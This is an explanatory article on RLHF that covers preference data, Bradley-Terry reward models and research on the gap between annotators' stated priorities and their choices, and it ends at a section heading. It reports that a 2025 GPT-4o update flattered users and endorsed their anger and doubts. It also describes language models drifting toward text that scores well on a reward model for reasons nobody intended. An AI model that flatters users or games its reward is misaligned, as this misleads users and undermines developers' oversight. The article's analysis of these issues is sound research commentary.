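# Stated values, revealed choices and what reward models learn from preference data

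## Preference data, reward models and two ways of learning what people value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A developer starts with a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text, and has it write several responses to the same prompt. People pick the response they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a measurable goal.

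Annotators are the people who compare or rate responses, whether as paid workers or as ordinary users of a chatbot. The records of their choices are called preference data. Developers rely on this data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either.

A person's choice between two answers is evidence of what they value, but researchers can also ask them directly. Someone who says accuracy matters most in an AI system may still pick the friendlier of two answers, and a reward model trained only on such choices will not reflect what that person said.

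### How annotators compare responses

An annotator usually reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers also collect feedback from chatbot users, by occasionally asking them to choose between two answers or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer.

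Most of the detail on these scales never reaches the reward model. Lambert notes in the textbook's chapter on preference data that Anthropic and others reduce the ratings to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" are recorded the same way. Meta tried to keep the difference when it trained Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap in score where annotators had a stronger preference, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale.

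The loss matters because weak preferences are less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first marked it as much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had marked it as slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Although the sample was tiny, the result led the researchers to leave out the "slightly better" pairs when they tested models.

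Choosing a response shows only that the annotator preferred it to the alternative, and both may be wrong. Paid annotators also seldom choose by their own judgment alone. Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that developers generally give them detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritize. The instructions OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, for example, include pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Part of what looks like the annotator's preference may therefore be the developer's.

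### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so annotators should choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

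The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number when it reaches the end of a response. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives the rule for fitting it. For each comparison the developer computes a loss,

loss = −log P(chosen response over rejected response),

and adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss as small as possible. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The surprising choice also moves the scores more: a choice of B pulls them together about 2.7 times as hard as a choice of A pushes them apart. These pulls and pushes balance exactly when annotators choose A 73% of the time. Given enough comparisons of the same pair, then, the gap in score settles where the predicted share of choices equals the observed share.

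The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Since annotators always compare responses to the same prompt, the amount added could even differ between prompts without worsening the model's fit. The data therefore identify only differences between scores on the same prompt. If a reward model gives 4 to a recipe and 1 to a letter of condolence, it doesn't follow that annotators would think more highly of the recipe. One network computes all the scores, so they aren't random across prompts, but the comparisons don't determine how scores on different prompts relate. Inferring values from a reward model therefore requires comparing responses to the same prompt.

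Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, and its fit is rough. According to Lambert and Calandra, early reward models agreed with annotators on 60–75% of comparisons held back from training. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because if people split 73 to 27 over a pair, no model can predict more than 73% of their choices on it. It is harder to say how much of the rest is noise and how much is something real that a single score cannot express.

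### From scores to a trained language model

Before any of this, the developer normally fine-tunes the base model on examples of good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Then reinforcement learning begins. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In symbols, the algorithm maximises

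E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the responses y that the language model π writes to prompts x. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt changes nothing here either, since training adjusts the responses and never the prompts. The data leave that constant undetermined, which is harmless for training but can badly mislead someone who inspects the scores.

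The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text that annotators compared. If training optimises any imperfect score too hard, the language model will drift towards text that scores well for reasons no annotator had in mind. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, therefore describe the reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values. That caution is sensible, but the reward model's values still matter, because training favours whatever the score favours, whether or not anyone intended it.

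### Human comparisons, written principles and AI judges

Laboratories now often use a language model in place of a human annotator. The model reads a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and picks the response that fits the principles better. The developer can then fit a reward model to these picks, as with human comparisons. Anthropic introduced this technique in 2022 as constitutional AI. Lambert's *Lecture 7* (2026) describes AI feedback as having become the default, and cost is an obvious reason. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent.

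According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Research on combining human and AI preference data has favoured sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to models. Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. This may be right if the standard is what people choose, but it is less reassuring if those choices are themselves a biased guide to what people value.

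Anthropic's documents describe getting preference data from both Claude and people. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, a long statement of the values it wants the model to have, which it treats as the final authority over all other training. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic still uses people too, and its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to paid workers.

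OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target for training and evaluation. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals with different weights, including whether answers were correct, whether they fitted the Model Spec and whether users liked them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Human feedback can therefore change a model's behaviour without being the main reward signal.

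According to Lambert's textbook, the exact balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is not publicly known, and as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

Written principles also let people influence a model by saying what they want, whereas annotators influence it by choosing between responses. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the document in places where respondents disagreed with it.

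### Stated and revealed preference

Economists and survey researchers have long argued over these two kinds of evidence. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, with no claims about what goes on in the buyer's head. A shopper who buys bread and cheese when bread and fruit would have cost no more has revealed a preference for the bread and cheese. To be consistent, the same shopper must not buy the bread and fruit on another day when the bread and cheese is also affordable. An economist who sees enough purchases at different prices can reconstruct a ranking of everything the shopper might buy, but only if the economist knows what else the shopper could have afforded and the shopper's tastes stay the same in the meantime. Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choosing something and preferring it are different things, according to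 Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a short history of the subject.

Stated preferences are what people report when asked. A survey may have them rate how important something is from 0 to 100, rank a list of priorities, or describe what they care about in their own words. Economists use the method to value things that nobody buys, for instance by asking households what they would pay for a cleaner river. The obvious weakness is that respondents don't have to give anything up for what they say they value.

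Writers on machine learning often use "revealed preference" loosely, for any preference inferred from choices or ratings instead of from what a person says. To an economist, the term means a set of assumptions that permit the step from choices to preferences, and ratings of model responses don't qualify. For this reason, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which pairs a survey of 1,500 people with their ratings of live conversations, calls such ratings "contextual preferences".

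Those assumptions often fail when people annotate responses. An annotator has no budget and gives up nothing by picking the worse answer. Someone moving a slider isn't choosing between goods. A paid worker may be following instructions, and will probably never have to act on the medical or legal advice in the response. A ChatGPT user who wanted the answer is closer to Samuelson's shopper, while the paid worker, who only imagines wanting it, is in some ways closer to the household asked about a hypothetical river.

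In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three assumptions developers make when they treat annotations as preferences: that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the truth when people disagree. They accept that this is a fair approximation when one response is plainly better than the other. They doubt it for contested or value-laden material, where an annotator may have no settled view to report.

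### Two profiles for one person

A value profile is the relative weight that a person, a dataset or a model gives to different values. One person can have two profiles, one in their statements and one in their choices. The unit of measurement for choices is the choice weight, which is how strongly a feature of a response raises or lowers the chance that someone chooses that response.

A hypothetical annotator says that accuracy matters twice as much as warmth, but the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices best when warmth adds 1 to a response's score and accuracy adds 0.5. If the annotator compares an accurate, blunt response with a warm one that contains a mistake, the warm response scores 0.5 higher, and the model predicts that they will choose it 62% of the time. The annotator's stated weights would rank the accurate response higher.

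When choices and statements differ like this, the reward model should learn the profile in the choices, going by the formula alone, because nothing else enters the loss. But several things complicate this. The candidate responses may rarely force a choice between accuracy and warmth, in which case the choices reveal little about how the annotator would trade one for the other. The developer also fits the same reward model to thousands of other people's choices. The reward model also inherits tendencies from the base model's earlier training, and instructions and written principles add stated values, though usually the company's rather than the annotator's.

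Researchers also disagree about whether the stated profile is the better one to have. These questions would matter little in practice if real annotators chose roughly as they said they would.

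## How far annotators' choices depart from the priorities they state

To find out whether annotators choose as they say they would, researchers need both stated priorities and choices from the same people. Most preference datasets contain only choices, but PRISM contains survey answers and ratings from 1,500 people. Kirk and colleagues collected it in November and December 2023 from crowdworkers who talked to 21 language models. Other researchers have since used it to test whether people who call an attribute important favor responses that have it. The answer depends heavily on how they measure the attribute.

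### What PRISM's participants said mattered

In the survey, participants rated their agreement with eight statements of the form "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" by moving a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 0 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on it.

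Most participants then held about six conversations, two on any topic they liked, two on something tied to their values, and the rest on something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model for at least one more turn.

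Afterwards, participants went back to the opening reply they had rated highest. They judged how well it had performed on seven of the eight attributes in the survey, and how much each had mattered to their choice ("I chose this response because it was well-written"). Kirk and colleagues left out the eighth, personalisation, because none of the models adapted to the user. Unlike most developers, they gave participants no guidelines on what a good reply looks like.

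Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the data for the 1,396 participants who completed at least one conversation. The table below shows the averages. Its last two columns cover only the replies that participants liked best.

| Attribute | Stated importance | Importance as a reason for choosing | Perceived performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
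| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Well-written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

Nearly everyone wants helpful, factual and well-written answers. People disagree much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. Their ratings averaged 54 but spanned the whole slider, with a standard deviation of 26, compared with 14 for helpfulness.

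Going by these averages, participants' stated priorities hardly differ from the reasons they gave for their choices. Helpfulness, factuality and good writing rank highest in both. Values are the exception, rising from 54 as a stated priority to 67 as a reason. But participants marked values as not applicable in 21% of the unguided conversations, so the average of 67 leaves out many conversations in which values played no part.

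Group averages can match even when individuals are inconsistent. If half the participants prioritised safety in the survey and creativity in their conversations, and the other half did the reverse, the averages would still match. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared the answers person by person, and found only weak correlations between the priorities participants stated and the reasons they later gave. Those reasons did correlate strongly with how well participants thought the reply had performed on the same attribute, except for safety. Kirk and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the weak link, including that a given attribute never became relevant in many conversations.

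The reasons annotators give are still self-reports, however, and reward models aren't trained on them. The ratings are closer to what reward models learn from.

### What earned higher ratings

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 replies to opening messages. They modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect removes whatever the replies in one conversation have in common, such as the topic, the participant's mood and how generously they use the slider, leaving only the differences between replies to the same prompt. The model effect removes the general popularity of each of the 21 models, and the position effect removes any advantage from a reply's place on the screen. Each choice weight is the change in rating, in points, when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay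 the same.

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text. Seven were proxies for the seven attributes in the survey. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, for safety they counted cautionary phrases such as "seek professional help", and for helpfulness they measured how close in meaning the reply was to the prompt. The other five, which the survey had not mentioned, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and the language of refusals and disclaimers ("as an AI language model").

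Length had the largest weight. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points per standard deviation, while refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. Among the text proxies, similarity to the prompt added 3.69 points and coherence added 1.58, but cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05).

The five features missing from the survey explain at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text proxies do. With model and position alone, the regression explains 19.5% of the variation within conversations. Adding the proxies raises this to 22.6%, and adding the five features instead raises it to 23.1%. Adding all twelve raises it to 25.6%, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

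The length effect is surprising because Kirk and colleagues had tried to prevent it. They instructed every model to keep its answers to around 50 words and capped the output. The median reply was 57 words, and the cap cut off 12.9% of replies in mid-sentence. The remaining variation was still enough to make length the strongest predictor.

The regression adjusts for the model, so the effect of length does not simply reflect better models writing more. A smaller effect also appears in the later turns of each conversation, where participants compared two replies from the same model. In those turns, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a gain of 1.84 points.

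People may prefer longer replies because they have room for more of what they asked for. Length had more weight when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Ratings alone can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for the qualities that tend to come with it, so any reward model trained on them has the same ambiguity.

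The length effect does not strictly contradict the survey either, since none of the eight statements concerned length. The survey had a box for other wishes, which 332 participants used. Several of them asked for short or concise answers, but they were too few to show how common the wish was.

### Whether people reward what they prioritise

A fairer test of consistency uses only the attributes that participants could rank. If stated priorities guide choices, people who care more about factuality than others do should give it more weight when they rate replies.

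Since most people put most attributes near the top of the slider, Chen and colleagues first converted the answers into relative priorities. They subtracted each participant's average across the seven attributes and divided by that participant's standard deviation. (This meant dropping 33 people who had given all seven the same score.) They then let each weight vary with the priority:

weight for this person = average weight + γ × relative priority

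If γ is zero, people who prioritise an attribute reward it no more than anyone else does. If γ is 1, someone who places factuality one standard deviation above their own average gives it one more rating point of weight than someone who places it at their average.

Across the seven text proxies, the average γ was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues had planned this test before estimating any of their main results, and they found no reliable link between stated priorities and choices. They also shuffled the survey answers among participants 1,000 times, and pairing people with their own answers did no better than chance. The best evidence of consistency was that people who prioritised helpfulness gave more weight to similarity to the prompt. After correction for testing seven attributes at once, this result was statistically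 significant only when the researchers used the original slider scores instead of relative priorities.

The text proxies are crude, so this result alone is limited evidence that people's stated priorities have almost nothing to do with what they reward. A reply full of dates and proper names gets a high factuality score even if every date is wrong. Chen and colleagues compared the proxies with participants' own perceptions, and most matched poorly. The standardised association with perceived factuality was 0.01 for the count of numbers and names and 0.09 for length. Cautionary phrases had no positive association with perceived safety. Only the proxies for coherence and for multiple viewpoints clearly tracked the perceptions they were meant to represent.

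So the test could easily have come out near zero even if everyone had rewarded exactly what they said they valued.

### Judging attributes by other people's perceptions

Chen and colleagues therefore used a different measure. After each conversation, participants had rated their favourite reply on attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. The researchers averaged these ratings for each of the 21 models to get a profile of how people perceive it. They could then check whether people who prioritise safety give higher ratings to the models that others perceive as safe.

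To avoid circularity, the researchers built the profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each rater's perceptions that the rater's priorities could predict, in case people who care about safety tend to see it more often.

With these profiles, the average γ rose to 0.93. The researchers also tried an intermediate measure that combined all twelve text features, weighted to predict what participants perceived. Its average γ fell between the earlier value and 0.93.

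| How the attribute is measured | Average γ, each measure alone (standard error) | Average γ, all three together (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature designed to match it | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| A mix of features fitted to perceptions | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.33 (0.14) |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 (0.23) | 0.85 (0.23) |

The 0.93 could also arise if participants with certain priorities were just better at telling strong models from weak ones, regardless of safety or factuality. This is possible because good models tend to seem good at everything. The seven profiles have an average correlation of 0.92 across the models.

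To test whether general quality explained the result, Chen and colleagues deliberately mismatched the pairs, for example by combining a person's priority for safety with each model's profile for creativity. If it did, the wrong profile should work about as well as the right one, because the profiles are so similar. The wrong profiles did not work as well. Over six ways of mismatching the attributes, the average γ was −0.06 and the largest was 0.28. The researchers also subtracted each model's overall perceived quality, leaving only what made it unusually strong or weak on a particular attribute, and γ was still clearly positive at 0.29. People therefore seem to favour models that are strong on the specific attributes they prioritise.

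The checks can't establish that perceptions are the right level to look for consistency. A profile averages many people's views, so it is steadier than a feature of a single reply, and steadier measures usually show stronger relationships. The perceptions also cover only replies that someone had already chosen as best.

The average also hides differences between attributes. When all three measures compete, γ for the perceived profiles is 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for coherence, but only 0.31 for creativity and 0.17 for reflecting one's values, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. The result for values is unsurprising, because strangers' judgments that a model reflects their own values are weak evidence that it reflects someone else's. The method is weakest on the attribute participants disagreed about most, so it can't show whether people who want a model to share their values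 reward one that does.

Even where stated priorities are linked to choices, the link is modest. At the average of 0.93, a person who places an attribute one standard deviation above their own average and another who places it one standard deviation below theirs would differ by just under two rating points in the weight they give it. By comparison, the best and worst replies in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

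This way of getting stated priorities into the reward model also has a practical problem. A profile belongs to a model, so every reply from that model gets the same score. Developers often train on several responses that one language model wrote to the same prompt, and a profile cannot distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues have good evidence that priorities are related to which models people like, but much weaker evidence that they are related to which of two replies from the same model people pick.

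### What people say about length

Participants could also state preferences outside the survey. After each conversation, they wrote a few sentences about what had been good or bad and what they would change. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length. They found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers, and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

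These requests did match the ratings. The researchers took the share of a participant's other conversations that contained requests for shorter answers and subtracted the share that contained requests for longer ones. When this net share was one standard deviation higher, the weight on length was 0.78 points lower. When they counted only earlier conversations, so that the requests came before the rating, the difference was 0.68 points.

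The estimate implies that raising a person's net share of requests for brevity from zero to one would lower their weight on length by 6.16 points, enough to cancel the average preference for longer replies, though hardly anyone asked for brevity every time. Once the model included these requests, relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about length.

So people can tell researchers something useful about their choice weights, at least when the subject is as concrete as length. However, Chen and colleagues came up with this analysis after seeing other results. Their search rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified, and about a quarter of the comments they flagged were not requests. Requests also showed no link with the weight on length in the same conversation, where one might expect the link to be strongest. Participants wrote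 these comments after seeing the replies, so the requests are partly complaints about those replies. Someone who has just read three rambling answers may ask for brevity without having thought about it before.

The reasons participants gave for their choices were much less informative about length or any other measured feature, and instead reflected how they perceived the replies. How strongly someone cited an attribute was associated with how well they thought the reply had performed on it (0.55 on a standardised scale), but barely with any measured difference in the text (0.03 or less). An annotator who writes "I chose this because it was informative" may be reporting an honest impression, but a developer who reads it won't learn that the chosen reply was also the longest.

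### How much personal information helps to predict choices

The size of the gap matters most to a developer who wants to predict what a particular person will prefer. Chen and colleagues studied 1,309 participants with at least four conversations each, set some conversations aside, and tried to predict which of two replies the person had rated higher. They started with a pooled model, which fits one set of weights to everyone. It got 65.8% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing.

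They then added information about the individual. Some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Information added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, applied to perceived profiles | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
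| Feature weights from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Favourite models from the person's other ratings | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Requests about length, and similar comments | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| No personal information, but a stronger pooled model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Adding the best personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. Replacing the simple pooled model with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns, improved it by 1.11 points, or about one more in every 90. Some additions lowered accuracy because they gave the model more weights to estimate and little signal to estimate them from.

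On this test, a person's own ratings in other conversations helped hardly any more than what they said about themselves, so the result doesn't prove that self-descriptions are worthless.

People differ in lasting ways in how they weigh features such as length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9% of participants prefer shorter replies when everything else is equal, but it is difficult to identify them. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the feature weights separately in each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Even in simulated data where people differed by the estimated amounts, the correlations were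 no higher than about 0.04. The median of six conversations per person is too few to estimate individual weights reliably.

PRISM supports only limited conclusions about annotators' consistency. A weak relationship between a person's stated priorities and their ratings might mean that the person is inconsistent, or that six conversations are too few to learn what they reward.

PRISM has other limits. Its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who earned £9 an hour and had no lasting stake in the answers. Its models date from late 2023, and several could barely hold a conversation. But the findings held up when Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants in 2025 for *PRISM-X*. Of these, 92% still endorsed the instructions for AI they had written two years before, and reply length still predicted which answer they picked from newer models.

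### More choices from fewer people

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected many more choices than PRISM from far fewer people. The researchers hired 60 readers through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Each reader first answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and motives for reading, and about how important they found twelve qualities, such as rich characters or an original style. Each reader then compared 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poetry and amateur stories, and some were written by language models.

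When Chung and colleagues trained a small language model on 90 of a reader's choices, it predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy. Their best method using survey answers and demographics was 62.4% accurate for readers whose other choices were in its training data, and 63.4% accurate for readers absent from that data. They conclude that stated preferences had limited use for predicting choices.

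Much of the 13-point difference may be an artefact. The researchers trained the small language model for ten rounds, tested it after each one, and reported the round with the best score on the test pairs. Each test had only ten pairs, so luck could have raised the best score considerably. A program that guessed at random in every round would average about 74% if only its best score out of ten were kept. The true inflation must be smaller because the rounds of real training resemble one another, and its size depends on whether the researchers picked a round separately for each test, but 75.8% is probably still too high.

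Methods that didn't involve this kind of selection show almost no gap. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was right about 62% of the time after training on 90 of a reader's own choices. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 61.4% of the time when given only the reader's survey answers and demographics, and 61.4% when given a written profile that another model had produced from 90 choices. The best survey-based method did use test results to decide when to stop training, but over several hundred pairs at a time, so luck is much less likely to have raised its score. On these figures, a questionnaire was about as useful as 90 choices. LiteraryTaste shows that simple methods don't predict choices well from either source, and that combining the two didn't produce a clear improvement.

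Some readers' statements fit their choices. Chung and colleagues grouped readers by their choices, and one group of nine leaned towards suspense. All nine had said in the survey that they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers. But the researchers noticed the match afterwards, and many of the answers that readers in a group shared had no obvious connection with their choices.

Choices have a clearer advantage in simpler settings. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment on decisions involving risk, people on average conveyed their preferences to AI agents better by making choices than by describing what they wanted. An agent that had seen a person's choices predicted their decisions about as well as a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, which got 75% right. A few well-chosen questions provided much of the benefit. Risky options differ mainly in what they pay and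 how likely they are to pay it, so a few choices can reveal a lot. Chatbot replies can differ in tone, length, accuracy, politics and much else, so it takes many more choices to work out which of these a person was responding to.

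## Why choices and statements come apart

Psychologists and survey researchers had explanations for this kind of gap long before anyone trained a reward model. Which explanation is right affects whether a developer should trust people's choices over their statements. That might be reasonable if people describe themselves inaccurately, but their choices are no better a guide if they had no opinion about the responses in the first place. The table below lists the main explanations and what we would expect to see if each were true.

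| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| People have limited insight into their own judgments | Choices are steady, but people misreport what drives them |
| People say what sounds good | Statements lean towards respectable qualities, and less so in private |
| People build preferences on the spot | Answers shift with the wording, the order or the type of question |
| People answer without having an opinion | Repeated answers are close to random |
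| People read words such as "helpful" differently | Each person is consistent, and people agree more once the question is concrete |
| Annotators follow labelling instructions | Choices shift when the instructions change |
| Annotators guess what the model can handle | Choices shift with what they have seen the model do |

Several of these can be true of the same person, so a single dataset rarely settles the matter.

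### Poor self-knowledge and flattering answers

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people give a plausible theory of what should have mattered, and their explanation is correct only if that theory is correct. Chen and colleagues, who review this literature, cite later work in which people explained choices they had never made.

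In PRISM, statements matched choices a good deal better once Chen and colleagues measured each quality by other people's perceptions instead of text features. This is evidence against limited insight as the whole explanation, because limited insight alone would keep the match poor even when researchers measured each quality as annotators perceive it. The explanation also assumes that people have steady choice weights to misreport, and six conversations per person were too few to check that.

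Psychologists use the lens model to describe how a reader judges something they can't observe directly, such as how informative a response is, from cues they can see, such as its length. A reader could know that they value informative answers without knowing that they judge informativeness by length.

People may also know their preferences but misreport them, because wanting facts from a chatbot sounds better than wanting praise. PRISM participants rated factuality as almost maximally important, which fits this explanation but fits a sincere wish for facts equally well. If everyone had inflated their factuality rating by the same ten points, the person-by-person comparisons would not have changed, since they depend only on who gave higher ratings than whom. Researchers could test this explanation properly by varying how private the answers are.

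The same pressure can act on choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it better norms.

### Preferences built on the spot, and no preference at all

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people seldom have a complete ranking of options. Instead, they form a preference when asked for one, based on whatever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. Wording also affects how people respond, so a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate gets a different response from the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate.

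On this view, people construct a preference each time they move a survey slider or choose between two responses. The two tasks bring different considerations to mind, so the resulting preferences differ, and neither is more real than the other.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers put the same political questions to the same people at different times, the answers on several issues barely correlated. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and attribute them to politeness or a wish not to look ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change its results substantially. Some annotation interfaces offer a tie button, but it records a judgment that the two responses are equally good, so it isn't a substitute for "don't know".

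### Testing annotators for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out which of these applies before they pool answers. The researchers sort annotations into four types and look for examples in PRISM.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | What they recommend | Cases in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing; the task demanded an answer | Leave it out or give it less weight | 25 |
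| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it | 1 |

In each of the 44 cases, a participant scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One participant saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a constructed preference because a reader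 could find the answer either balanced or evasive. The artefacts were replies that only repeated the user's message. One participant scored such a reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another.

These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers counted only inconsistent cases. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers judged whether a stable preference about the content was plausible, decided that for greetings it was not, and then found that every inconsistency over generic content was a non-attitude. The differences in greeting scores may also have a reasonable explanation, since PRISM participants scored replies alongside others. The same greeting might earn 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a livelier one.

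The paper's two estimates of how often people are inconsistent differ widely. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix that uses a much wider pool, the share is 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Matching every opening reply in PRISM with the other replies to the same prompt would produce about that many pairs. If the pool consists mostly of such pairs, many of the "inconsistencies" are people reasonably giving different scores to different replies.

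The second dataset gives cleaner evidence. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100, and told participants to use their own values in between.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, yet the same participant's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the ratings of these pairs. In the other four, one prompt seemed clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. Participants rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

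The result depends on whether the "equivalent" prompts are equivalent. One pair asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one participant rated the two versions 100 and 0. But the group rated one version 15 points higher on average, so participants may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers didn't. The pair on finding weaknesses in software is more convincing. Its two versions averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of participants gave them scores more than 30 points apart. The wording seems to have shifted people's ratings in opposite directions, which is consistent with participants forming their preferences on the spot, but also with participants answering carelessly.

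### Removing the inconsistent annotators

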